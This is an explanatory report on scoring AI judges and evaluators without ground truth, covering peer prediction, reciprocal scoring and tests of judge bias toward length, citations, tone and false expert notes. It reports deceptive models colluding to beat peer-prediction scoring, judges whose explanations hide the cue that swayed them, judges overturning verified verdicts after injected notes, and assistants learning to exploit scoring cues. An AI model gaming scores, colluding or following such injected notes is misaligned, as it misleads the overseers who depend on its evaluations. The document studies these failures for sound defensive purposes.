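The rule works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Former teachers who regret leaving have one more reason than contented ones to think regret is common. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how many people share their regret, even if they know they are in a minority. The contented ones likewise expect the group to underestimate contentment. They were wrong in this example, but answering honestly still gave them the highest expected reward.

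Prelec's proof assumes a very large number of respondents with the same prior beliefs, though later versions work with as few as three people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. Claiming to recognize a fake item heavily reduced a person's score, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which items were fake, and no comparable list of true and false answers exists for regrets about leaving teaching.

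Lehmann (2024) reviews these schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concludes that they need much more testing. One obstacle is that most are too complicated to explain to participants. This may matter less for AI judges, because a developer can train a model toward higher scores without explaining the scoring to it.

### When a shared cue pays better than honest work

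The counsellors could also coordinate on something other than the advice. Suppose half of the transcripts are long, length is unrelated to quality, and the counsellors agree 95% of the time about which ones look long. If both say "good" for the long transcripts and "bad" for the short ones, each scores log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 when they agree and log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 when they disagree. Without reading the transcripts, each averages about 0.49, two and a half times the average score for honest answers.

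Neither counsellor can easily fix this alone. If one goes back to honest reports while the other keeps reporting length, their reports match only half the time, and the honest one averages −0.83 until the company updates its probabilities.

The average score measures how much information one report carries about the other, not how much it carries about the quality of the advice. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. They consider methods that score reports only against other reports, work for any group of three or more judges, and need no advance knowledge of how judges' impressions are distributed. For every such method, they prove that in some situations all the judges would be better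 off reporting an easily observed cue instead of quality.

The proof uses a cue that judges can observe without effort and that matches between them exactly as often as their careful impressions do. The method can't distinguish reports of the cue from reports of careful impressions, so it pays the same for both, and judges can skip the work by reporting the cue. In the counsellors' case, a cue that matched only 80% of the time would be enough to make this possible.

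The theorem does not cover the original methods of Miller and colleagues and of Prelec, but knowing the true probabilities in advance doesn't solve the problem. If the company kept assuming an 80% match rate, two counsellors who reported length would still average 0.40.

Miller and colleagues discuss a related case in which an employee knows something about her boss's tastes and about the proposal she is judging. If her score depends on how well her report predicts her boss's, she will at least partly say what she thinks the boss wants to hear. They recommend asking for a separate rating of each feature that might help predict the other report. The company could ask its counsellors to rate length and friendliness as well as the quality of the advice, and use all three ratings in its predictions. This only helps with features that somebody has thought to ask about.

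It is unclear how often people coordinate this way in practice. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

### Occasional checks against a trusted judgment

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to drop peer prediction altogether. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judges a random share of the cases. Judges earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those cases and a flat fee on the rest. Honest work pays if

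p × (extra reward for a careful report in a checked case) > cost of careful work,

where p is the chance of a check. Suppose the company pays a counsellor £40 for agreeing with a senior colleague who has studied the transcript at length. A careful counsellor agrees with him 80% of the time and one who reports length agrees 50% of the time, so in a checked case careful reading is worth an extra £12. If it costs £2 of effort, p must exceed 2/12, and the company has to check just over one transcript in six.

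It might seem wasteful to pay a flat fee for the unchecked transcripts when peer prediction could provide some incentive there too. But at £10 a point, peer prediction pays about £3 more for reporting length than for honesty. For honest counsellors to end up better off than counsellors who all report length, the checks must make up for this as well as for the effort:

12p > 2 + 3(1 − p).

The company would then have to check more than one transcript in three. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the general-purpose peer-prediction methods they knew of never reduces the number of checks needed. With a flat fee, the checks only have to give one judge enough reason to do her job, while under peer prediction they must also outweigh the rewards of going along with the group.

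The flat-fee scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because each judge does best by being honest, whatever the others do. The researchers report that it worked well over three years in a large university class. But it assumes that an unbiased evaluator exists and that judges can't tell which cases the evaluator will check. A senior counsellor might be able to evaluate the quality of advice in a transcript, but not its effect on one teacher's life.

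### A very small model as the scorer

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to long written answers from language models. The method needs several participant models to answer questions and at least one separate scorer model, which can be much weaker than the participants.

1. Each participant answers the same question.
2. The scorer reads one participant's answer and estimates how probable another participant's exact answer is. It first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how they tend to respond.
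3. The scorer estimates the same probability without seeing the first participant's answer.
4. The first participant earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.
5. The procedure repeats for every pair of participants and every scorer, and each participant's scores are added up.

Scoring doesn't require deciding which answer is right. The researchers expect informative answers to score well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, while a wrong answer does little to help predict a right one.

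They prove two theorems about the method. The first shows that if the participants and scorers all share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues because the theorem assumes that each participant's only private information is its own answer, which rules out cues that take little effort to observe and on which the participants could coordinate.

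The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. It assumes instead that beliefs differ only by a limited amount and that everyone's are independent draws from the same population. Honest reporting is then approximately an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, if there are enough scorers (m) and participants (n):

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be evidence about another, L₀ limits how far beliefs differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four possible answers, setting I₀ and L₀ to 1, ε to 0.1 and δ to 5% gives about 1,500 scorers and 1,500 participants. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the main training experiment used one scorer and four participants, so the case for the method depends mostly on the experiments.

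The experiments used 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results, not to compute the scores. In the training experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scorer had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an ordinary AI judge's grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The answers came from four copies of one model, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so the method had an honest majority.

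Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer. Their explanation is that a capable scorer can work out much of the answer alone, so the other participant's answer makes little difference. A weak scorer has to rely on that answer, so a misleading one harms its prediction more. The same trend appeared with a model whose ordinary training on human ratings had led it to mislead people.

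The pattern is less regular for particular pairs of models. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. When the participants were copies of the scorer's own model, the figure fell to 54%. With a 3-billion-parameter scorer, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model outscored the deceptive copy only 44% of the time.

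Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. In one comparison, the best peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was right, and the best AI judge's grades had a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong variable tend to be low, so the comparison between these two is more informative than their size. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the peer-prediction correlation was −0.16. A developer with a judge that is both capable and trustworthy should probably use it.

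Every question in these experiments had a known answer, because the researchers needed the answers to check whether the method worked. The experiments therefore leave open how well the method does on questions without known answers. The differences between subjects are a reason for caution. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 across areas of mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Judging the teacher's advice seems closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

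Collusion is also unsolved, because both theorems consider only one participant deviating at a time. In one test with four participants and a scorer of similar size, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. A much smaller scorer was less vulnerable to multiple deceivers, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Models with similar training might also deviate together without colluding, since they can make the same mistakes.

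### Questions that never resolve

Forecasters face the same difficulty when a question will resolve only after many decades, or never. Under reciprocal scoring, they predict one another's forecasts. The city could ask two teams how much the bookkeeping course will raise participants' earnings over forty years, and reward each team for coming close to the other's median estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to aim for accuracy too.

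In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on questions that did resolve. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for threats to humanity's survival. Top forecasters would predict one another's views on long-range scenarios, on which explanations are insightful, and on which safety measures would help most. They argue that even modest improvements over one to five years would have enormous expected value. That is a good reason to try the method, but it isn't evidence that the method works over longer periods.

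The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. Suppose a published study puts the course's effect at £900 a year, but one team has found records suggesting that the effect is only £200. The team expects its rivals to rely on the study, so it will score best by answering £900. The city could reduce this problem by having the teams exchange evidence before they forecast.

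Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a scheme that is meant to reward such private information. People forecast in turn, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, there is a fixed chance that the market closes, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is rewarded for moving the market toward the final forecast r:

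payment = r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)],

where q₀ is the previous forecast and q is the forecaster's own. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it closes at 80%, and loses 0.09 if it closes at 50%. If everybody simply repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything from this formula.

A forecaster might still try to mislead those who come after her, since one of them will supply the final forecast. She gains less from this as later forecasters bring in more independent evidence. Suppose everyone has one independent clue that is right 80% of the time. By the paper's bound, 21 later forecasters are enough to bring the final forecast she expects within one percentage point of her own honest belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. The scheme therefore needs the most people on questions where each person knows little.

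The proof also assumes that participants are rational, share prior beliefs, and have clues that are independent given the true answer. Twenty-one copies of one model reading the same news story would not supply 21 independent clues. Srinivasan and colleagues note that there have been few experiments on peer prediction in general, and that their results have been mixed.

A simpler idea is to run an ordinary prediction market and settle it at its own final price. Lehmann doubts this would work, because the asset would have no underlying value and traders would just be guessing the final price. Researchers once settled a market this way after the scientific replications that traders were forecasting took too long. The market's prices had correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had believed that the real results would decide their winnings, so the episode isn't evidence for the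 idea.

### Scoring written reviews

Most of these schemes need a number or a multiple-choice answer, but a useful review of a paper or a training course is mostly prose. In 2024 Yuxuan Lu, Grant Schoenebeck and colleagues used a language model to estimate how much one written review helps to predict another. The problem is that two reviewers who have read only the abstract will write similar summaries, so each review will be easy to predict from the other.

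One version of the method therefore gives the language model a synopsis first:

score = log P(other review | my review, synopsis) − log P(other review | synopsis).

Once the model has the synopsis, anything a reviewer could have taken from it adds almost nothing to the review's score, because the model could already predict it. In a test on reviews from a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than those by the weaker GPT-3.5. Giving the model the synopsis widened the gap between human and AI reviews. Those AI reviewers are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better.

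The same approach could help with the counsellors' transcripts. If the company gave the scorer each transcript's length, reports based on length would earn almost no reward. But the scorer still couldn't discount a cue the company hadn't noticed, such as a confident tone that every AI judge favors.

### When peer prediction is worth using

If the company can run enough trusted checks to keep its judges honest, a flat fee with random checks is simpler and safer than peer prediction. Peer prediction makes more sense when there are far too many cases to check, or when the models being evaluated are capable enough to fool any available judge.

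The judges should then work separately and have different sources of error, which probably means using models from several developers. Most of them should be honest to begin with. The company should test how well a simple program can predict their reports from only the length, formatting and tone of the work being judged. If the program predicts a judge's report about as well as another judge's report does, the judges may be responding mainly to those features.

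The company also needs some cases of the same kind that have a better answer for comparison, such as participants' verdicts from the two-year trial of career advice. If the transcripts rated good by judges with high peer-prediction scores are no more likely than other transcripts to satisfy people two years later, the scores aren't measuring what the company wants. Success on mathematics questions would be a poor substitute for this test.

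Even with good results, it would be safer to use the scores to choose which judges or transcripts to examine more closely than to train an assistant on them, because the assistant would learn to exploit any cue that raises its score. The method needs a modest amount of computing. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, a run over about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary AI judge. If one judge's scores suddenly fall, its judgments may have become less careful, or it may be the only judge still basing its judgments on the transcripts, so someone should check before replacing it.

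## Testing AI judges for bias toward length, confidence and polish

Two judges can raise their peer-prediction scores by both responding to an answer's length. Length can also sway a single judge, as can a citation or a confident tone. Researchers measure these biases by adding one such feature to an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. The AI judges of 2026 show almost none of the earlier preference for answers in a particular position, and they now tend to mark down padded answers. They still react to citations and emotional language, and recent judges have reversed verdicts they had already checked after reading a false note attributed to an expert.

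### How the test works

The company that provides the career assistant could collect 200 questions about pensions and retraining, each with two answers, one of which a pension adviser has found to be better. Suppose the AI judge picks the better answer in 170 pairs. The company then adds three sentences of padding to each worse answer, changes nothing else, and runs the judge again. Now 25 verdicts change from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so the judge is right in only 150 pairs.

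Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The company should therefore also submit the original pairs a second time. If 6 verdicts change, the effect of the padding is

30/200 − 6/200 = 12 percentage points.

If padding made no difference, the changes would go in each direction about equally often, and a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen only about once in 3,000 tests.

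As a control, the company should add the padding to the better answers instead. The table shows how many of 200 verdicts each of three imaginary judges got right.

| Judge | No padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores padding | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Rewards padding | 170 | 150 | 184 |
| Punishes padding | 170 | 184 | 150 |

Without the control, the judge that marks down padding would seem to have improved. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports a real example among typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers added invented citations to 150 pairs of answers. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

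### What recent judges reward and punish

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that AI judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. The first two biases have since changed. Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After accounting for chance, swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts, but at most 6% of the newer ones'. In 500 pairs where the better answer was padded, all five newer judges penalised the padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The researchers told every judge to ignore length and order, so the effects may be larger with a less careful prompt.

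Fake citations seem to be a bigger problem. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 500 pairs of answers for each of several features. For citations, confidence and formatting, they added the feature to the wrong answer and left the right one plain or made it sound hesitant. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

| Feature favouring the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
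|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| Confident wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Professional formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Greater length | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| A claimed majority opinion | 95% | 88% | 90% |

The citation and confidence pairs came from the same collection of questions, so the gap between 79% and 99% is probably due to the citations rather than harder questions.

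Other judges penalize answers with bad citations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had judges score answers to 50 questions one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. An incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered the average score a GPT-4o judge gave from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as a factual error did, while padding lowered it only to 8.78. The size of the drop is puzzling because the researchers had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge scored at 9 or above. The newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests also rated better answers less favorably when those answers contained invented citations.

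The conflict may arise because judges accept plausible citations and penalize implausible ones. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their citations were implausible, and that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to penalize them.

Several older AI judges gave answers lower scores when they expressed uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked judges to mark 844 correct answers as right or wrong, with a reference answer for each. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain answers but only 73.7% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4 Turbo showed no penalty. In a separate comparison judged by Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty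 to GPT-4o's answers.

Telling AI judges what most people think of an answer has mixed effects. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges on 4,500 questions. A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered the scores from Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 1.6 points out of 10. A favourable note also lowered them, by about half a point, so the judge wasn't simply agreeing with the majority. None of the five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study showed a clear bias when told that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, but two typed decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%, so a company that adapts a well-tested judge has to test it again.

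Tone had the largest effect in the same study. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 language-model judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could distort the verdicts of 11 judges on which of two sources was safer. An assistant that apologizes to the teacher for getting her pension wrong might then look safer than one that got it right.

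### When a preference for polish does harm

Clear writing is part of good advice, so a judge that prefers it isn't necessarily biased. This makes the results on tone and padding harder to interpret. Both answers in those pairs reached the correct conclusion, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. Padding it or making it emotional may make it the worse answer, and then the judge is right to change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this about tone, and it seems to apply to padding too.

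*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested whether an AI judge prefers confident wording and whether that preference leads it to accept wrong answers. The judge, GPT-4o mini, compared pairs of answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English. When both answers were correct, it chose the confident one over the hesitant one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. When the confident answer was wrong and the hesitant one was correct, it chose the wrong answer in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

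The results had looked much worse in their pilot, where the judge accepted 95% of correct confident answers but only 60% of correct hesitant ones. The gap disappeared after the researchers replaced some unnatural phrasing, especially in Hindi. Awkward wording may also explain some of the penalties in other studies. For example, an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds partly like a refusal.

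A bias toward confidence can do harm even if it only breaks ties. The judge in this test had a reference answer, which made the errors easy to see. Nobody has a reference answer for the teacher's career, so many more comparisons will be close, and confidence may decide them. If the company trains its assistant on the verdicts, the assistant will also learn to leave out "probably" when the teacher needs to hear it.

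The company could test for this with pairs of answers where the uncertainty is real. Suppose how leaving would affect the teacher's pension depends on a rule that the government is still revising. One answer says her pension will fall by a tenth, and the other says it will probably fall by about a tenth but explains that the rule may change. The first answer is shorter and more confident, but it overstates how much anyone knows, so a judge that prefers it has a harmful bias. Preferring "Paris is the capital of France" to "I think Paris is the capital of France" does little harm.

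### Explanations that leave out the cue

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to detect these biases. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to explain each choice. They gave each text a false label, such as one saying that an expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950 or 2025.

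GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to an everyday question 72% of the time when labels dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Attributing the first answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, instead of the reverse, raised the first answer's share from 44% to 62%. The explanations from both models tested cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

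Each test used only 100 pairs, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance, and newer judges may give better explanations. But the result should concern anyone who judges advice long before its consequences are known, because the explanation may be all they can inspect. If the company suspects that a judge favours answers with an expert's name on them, it should remove the name and ask the judge again.

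### Finding a bias inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can look for the bias there. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues recorded these lists for original answers and for versions with an added cue. They then used cases where the score had clearly moved to find the typical change in the numbers, a direction v. Finally, they altered the hidden state h at one layer while the model was judging:

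h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue lowered the scores of clean answers, as if the cue were present. Subtracting it from answers that did contain the cue brought their scores back close to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result didn't come from disturbing the model in just any way.

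Xu and colleagues also used the hidden states to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least a point. On three sets of questions not used in training, their method ranked a randomly chosen affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The company could use these predictions to choose transcripts for human review.

The internal tests showed that changing this direction is enough to change scores, but not that cues affect scores only through it. They also used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A city that rents a judge from a large AI company usually can't see the judge's hidden states, so it would have to rely on the provider or the injection test.

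### Judges that gather their own evidence

Giving judges tools might reduce these biases, because they could look up the facts instead of relying on appearances. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) with judges that could run code, query databases or search the web. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and separate automatic checks supplied the right answer. The researchers then repeated each case with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

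| Judge | Correct verdicts without the note | Overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) |

In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had been moved into a database, as the task required, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. Deferring to the expert despite having confirmed the work accounted for 75% of Claude Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet's. The other two judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too soon. Telling a judge to investigate harder might not help, because the Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in cases where they had taken more steps.

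Some deference is reasonable, since a real expert's opinion is evidence. When the judges had been wrong on their own, the note was correct and sometimes corrected them. Sonnet gained 81 correct verdicts and lost 78, while Opus gained 150 and lost 287. A judge that abandons a count it has just made is much harder to defend. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 8% of correct verdicts.

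Brown and colleagues suspect that the problem is smaller where running a test can settle the matter. The evidence is mixed, because Opus and GPT-OSS-120B each reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on coding tasks that came with such tests. A case file from the city's course would contain much weaker evidence than a test result, along with remarks from trainers and caseworkers. The city could remove any earlier verdicts from the file before the judge reads it, then compare them with the judge's verdict.

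### Human evaluators on the same features

People are the usual alternative to AI judges, and they may have the same biases. In the test on stated uncertainty, nine people also judged 100 answers. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain versions and 87.0% accurate on the hesitant ones, so the added phrases affected them much less than they affected GPT-4o. However, these people also had reference answers, and might pay more attention to confidence without them.

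People do worse on other features. In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as AI ones. An earlier study by Keita Saito and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did, though that was before newer judges began to mark down padded answers. People also gave higher ratings to a flattering chatbot. Brown and colleagues didn't give their false notes to human reviewers, so their study doesn't show whether people would have stood by the count of 200 records.

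The company could run the injection test on its human raters before deciding which of them to replace. Each rater should see only one version of a pair, because someone who sees both may notice the change. People may well be less biased by one feature and the AI judge by another, in which case the company can divide the work between them.

### Repairs and what they leave

The best-known correction for length comes from the 2024 version of AlpacaEval, a test that has an AI judge compare models' answers. It uses regression to estimate how much length affects the verdicts, then calculates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. In a simplified version,

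log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bd,

where p is the chance that a model's answer wins, d is how much longer it is than its rival, a is the model's advantage at equal length, and b is the effect of length. If a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and the model's answers are one unit longer, it wins 67% of the time. Setting d to zero lowers this to 55%. The correction works on averages and assumes that extra length has no value. If one assistant writes longer answers because it mentions a pension deadline that the other misses, the correction takes away credit it deserves.

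Swapping the order of the answers is a cleaner way to correct for position bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison twice, once in each order, and declaring a tie or asking a person to decide if the verdicts differ. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging the two results removes position bias completely, because each answer appears once in each position. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Swapping doesn't reduce the effect of a false citation on the judge, because the citation moves with the answer.

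Rubrics make a judge's standards explicit, but they don't reliably change which features affect its scores. Gao, Chen and colleagues found that a detailed rubric lowered scores overall compared with a one-line prompt, but the relative penalty for each added feature stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues found that strict instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 without removing the bias.

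Warning a judge about a bias can help more than asking it to criticize its own verdict. When Yin and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.6 about false authority, its accuracy on pairs with invented citations rose from 79% to 91%. Self-criticism raised it only to 84%, because the judge often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still labeled its verdict unbiased. Self-criticism was more useful elsewhere, improving results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and feature. It helped less with length and citations when the researchers didn't tell the judge which bias to look for.

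These gains may be smaller than they seem because Yin and colleagues put the citations only on wrong answers, so a judge that distrusted every citation would also score well. The company should check whether the warning makes its judge reject correct answers with genuine sources. Brown and colleagues found a similar drawback when they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to rely on earlier reviews. With that instruction, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

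Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each err independently in 20% of cases would produce a wrong majority in about 10%. If they all err on the same cases, the figure stays at 20%. Lukassen and colleagues' results are closer to the second possibility, since largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of both the typed decision models and the 2026 language-model judges.

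These repairs all work best on biases that somebody has already thought of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used one language model to study another's mistakes, propose new biases and test them. The biases it found in seven small judges raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The method accepts any bias that raises the error rate at all, so some of its findings are probably due to chance, and the company should retest them on new pairs.

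A repair may also stop working when the company changes providers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that bias toward length varies between model families. Repeating the company's injection test takes 800 judgments, because the judge sees each of the 200 pairs twice unaltered, once with padding on the worse answer and once with padding on the better one. This would cost about $6 at the roughly $7 per 1,000 judgments that Lukassen and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

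## Whether AI evaluators inherit the bias toward checkable signals

Tests like the one for padding can't settle the broader objection of circularity, which is that AI evaluators inherit the same bias toward easy checks that they are meant to correct. The evidence partly supports this objection. Training models on checkable tasks also improves their performance on other tasks, but less than training on those tasks directly. AI judges also make so many of the same mistakes that a panel of them protects against error much less than its size suggests. The objection is strongest for outcomes that people dispute and weakest for those that are only slow to arrive.

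### The objection step by step

1. Developers train AI evaluators on checkable signals, and choose between them using the same signals.
2. An evaluator made this way is reliable only where those signals track the outcome that matters.
3. For a hard-to-measure outcome, nobody knows whether they do.
4. An AI evaluator's approval is therefore little reason to expect a good outcome.

Different sources support different parts of this argument. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that tests of AI models are not external to the models, because the same competitive pressures and incentives shape both. It is about safety tests, but the worry applies just as well to an AI judge of training courses. Christiano's 2019 argument that machine learning favours measurable goals supports the first two steps.

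The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that philosophy, and ethics most of all, may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other research that experiments can't settle. He still expects sufficiently advanced AI to become good at philosophy by default. He worries more about whether AI systems will use that ability.

### What a model knows and what it reports

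AI evaluators learn from pretraining as well as from the checkable signals developers train them on. In pretraining, a model may read a former teacher's memoir or a twenty-year study of retrained miners without anyone grading its understanding, and it may learn a good deal about how careers turn out that no developer could have checked. But pretraining data also favors measurable outcomes, because researchers write most about what they were able to measure. There are presumably far more reports on employment after one year than after ten.

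Later training affects which parts of this knowledge appear in the model's answers. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6 Astra nearly always recognized an unstudied research question when asked directly, but rarely said so in its ordinary answers. Carlsmith worries about a similar gap. Selection can widen it, because if the company compares two candidate judges on questions with known answers, it will reject the judge that understands careers better whenever the other scores higher on pensions. The first step is therefore wrong about where much of an evaluator's knowledge comes from, but mostly right about what determines whether anyone sees that knowledge.

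### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on questions with known answers, and a program or a second model checked their final answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat requests, and a reward model scored its whole answers without seeing a correct one. The researchers then tested every copy on both kinds of task.

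| Practice after pretraining | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that training on chat did, so the skill only partly carried over. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Five thousand mathematics problems can't have taught a model much about everyday requests, so the training probably brought out abilities it already had from pretraining.

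This is indirect evidence about evaluators, because the models were writing answers, not judging them. An AI judge also scored the open-ended answers, so part of the advantage of chat practice may come from the judge and the reward model favoring the same kinds of answers.

*Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) describes a narrower experiment, in which a model learned to run a thermal energy store by having a program check its plans. The model also learned to compare options and look ahead, which helped it run a much larger system and, to some extent, batteries. But it didn't learn to hedge against forecasting errors, because the program didn't reward hedging. An evaluator trained only on questions with definite answers might likewise fail to allow for uncertainty about the teacher's next twenty years, although the models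 in Vivalt's test gave fairly well-calibrated intervals.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports fast progress on software tasks with checkable answers and some progress on tasks that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The best models still went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year, so the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR.

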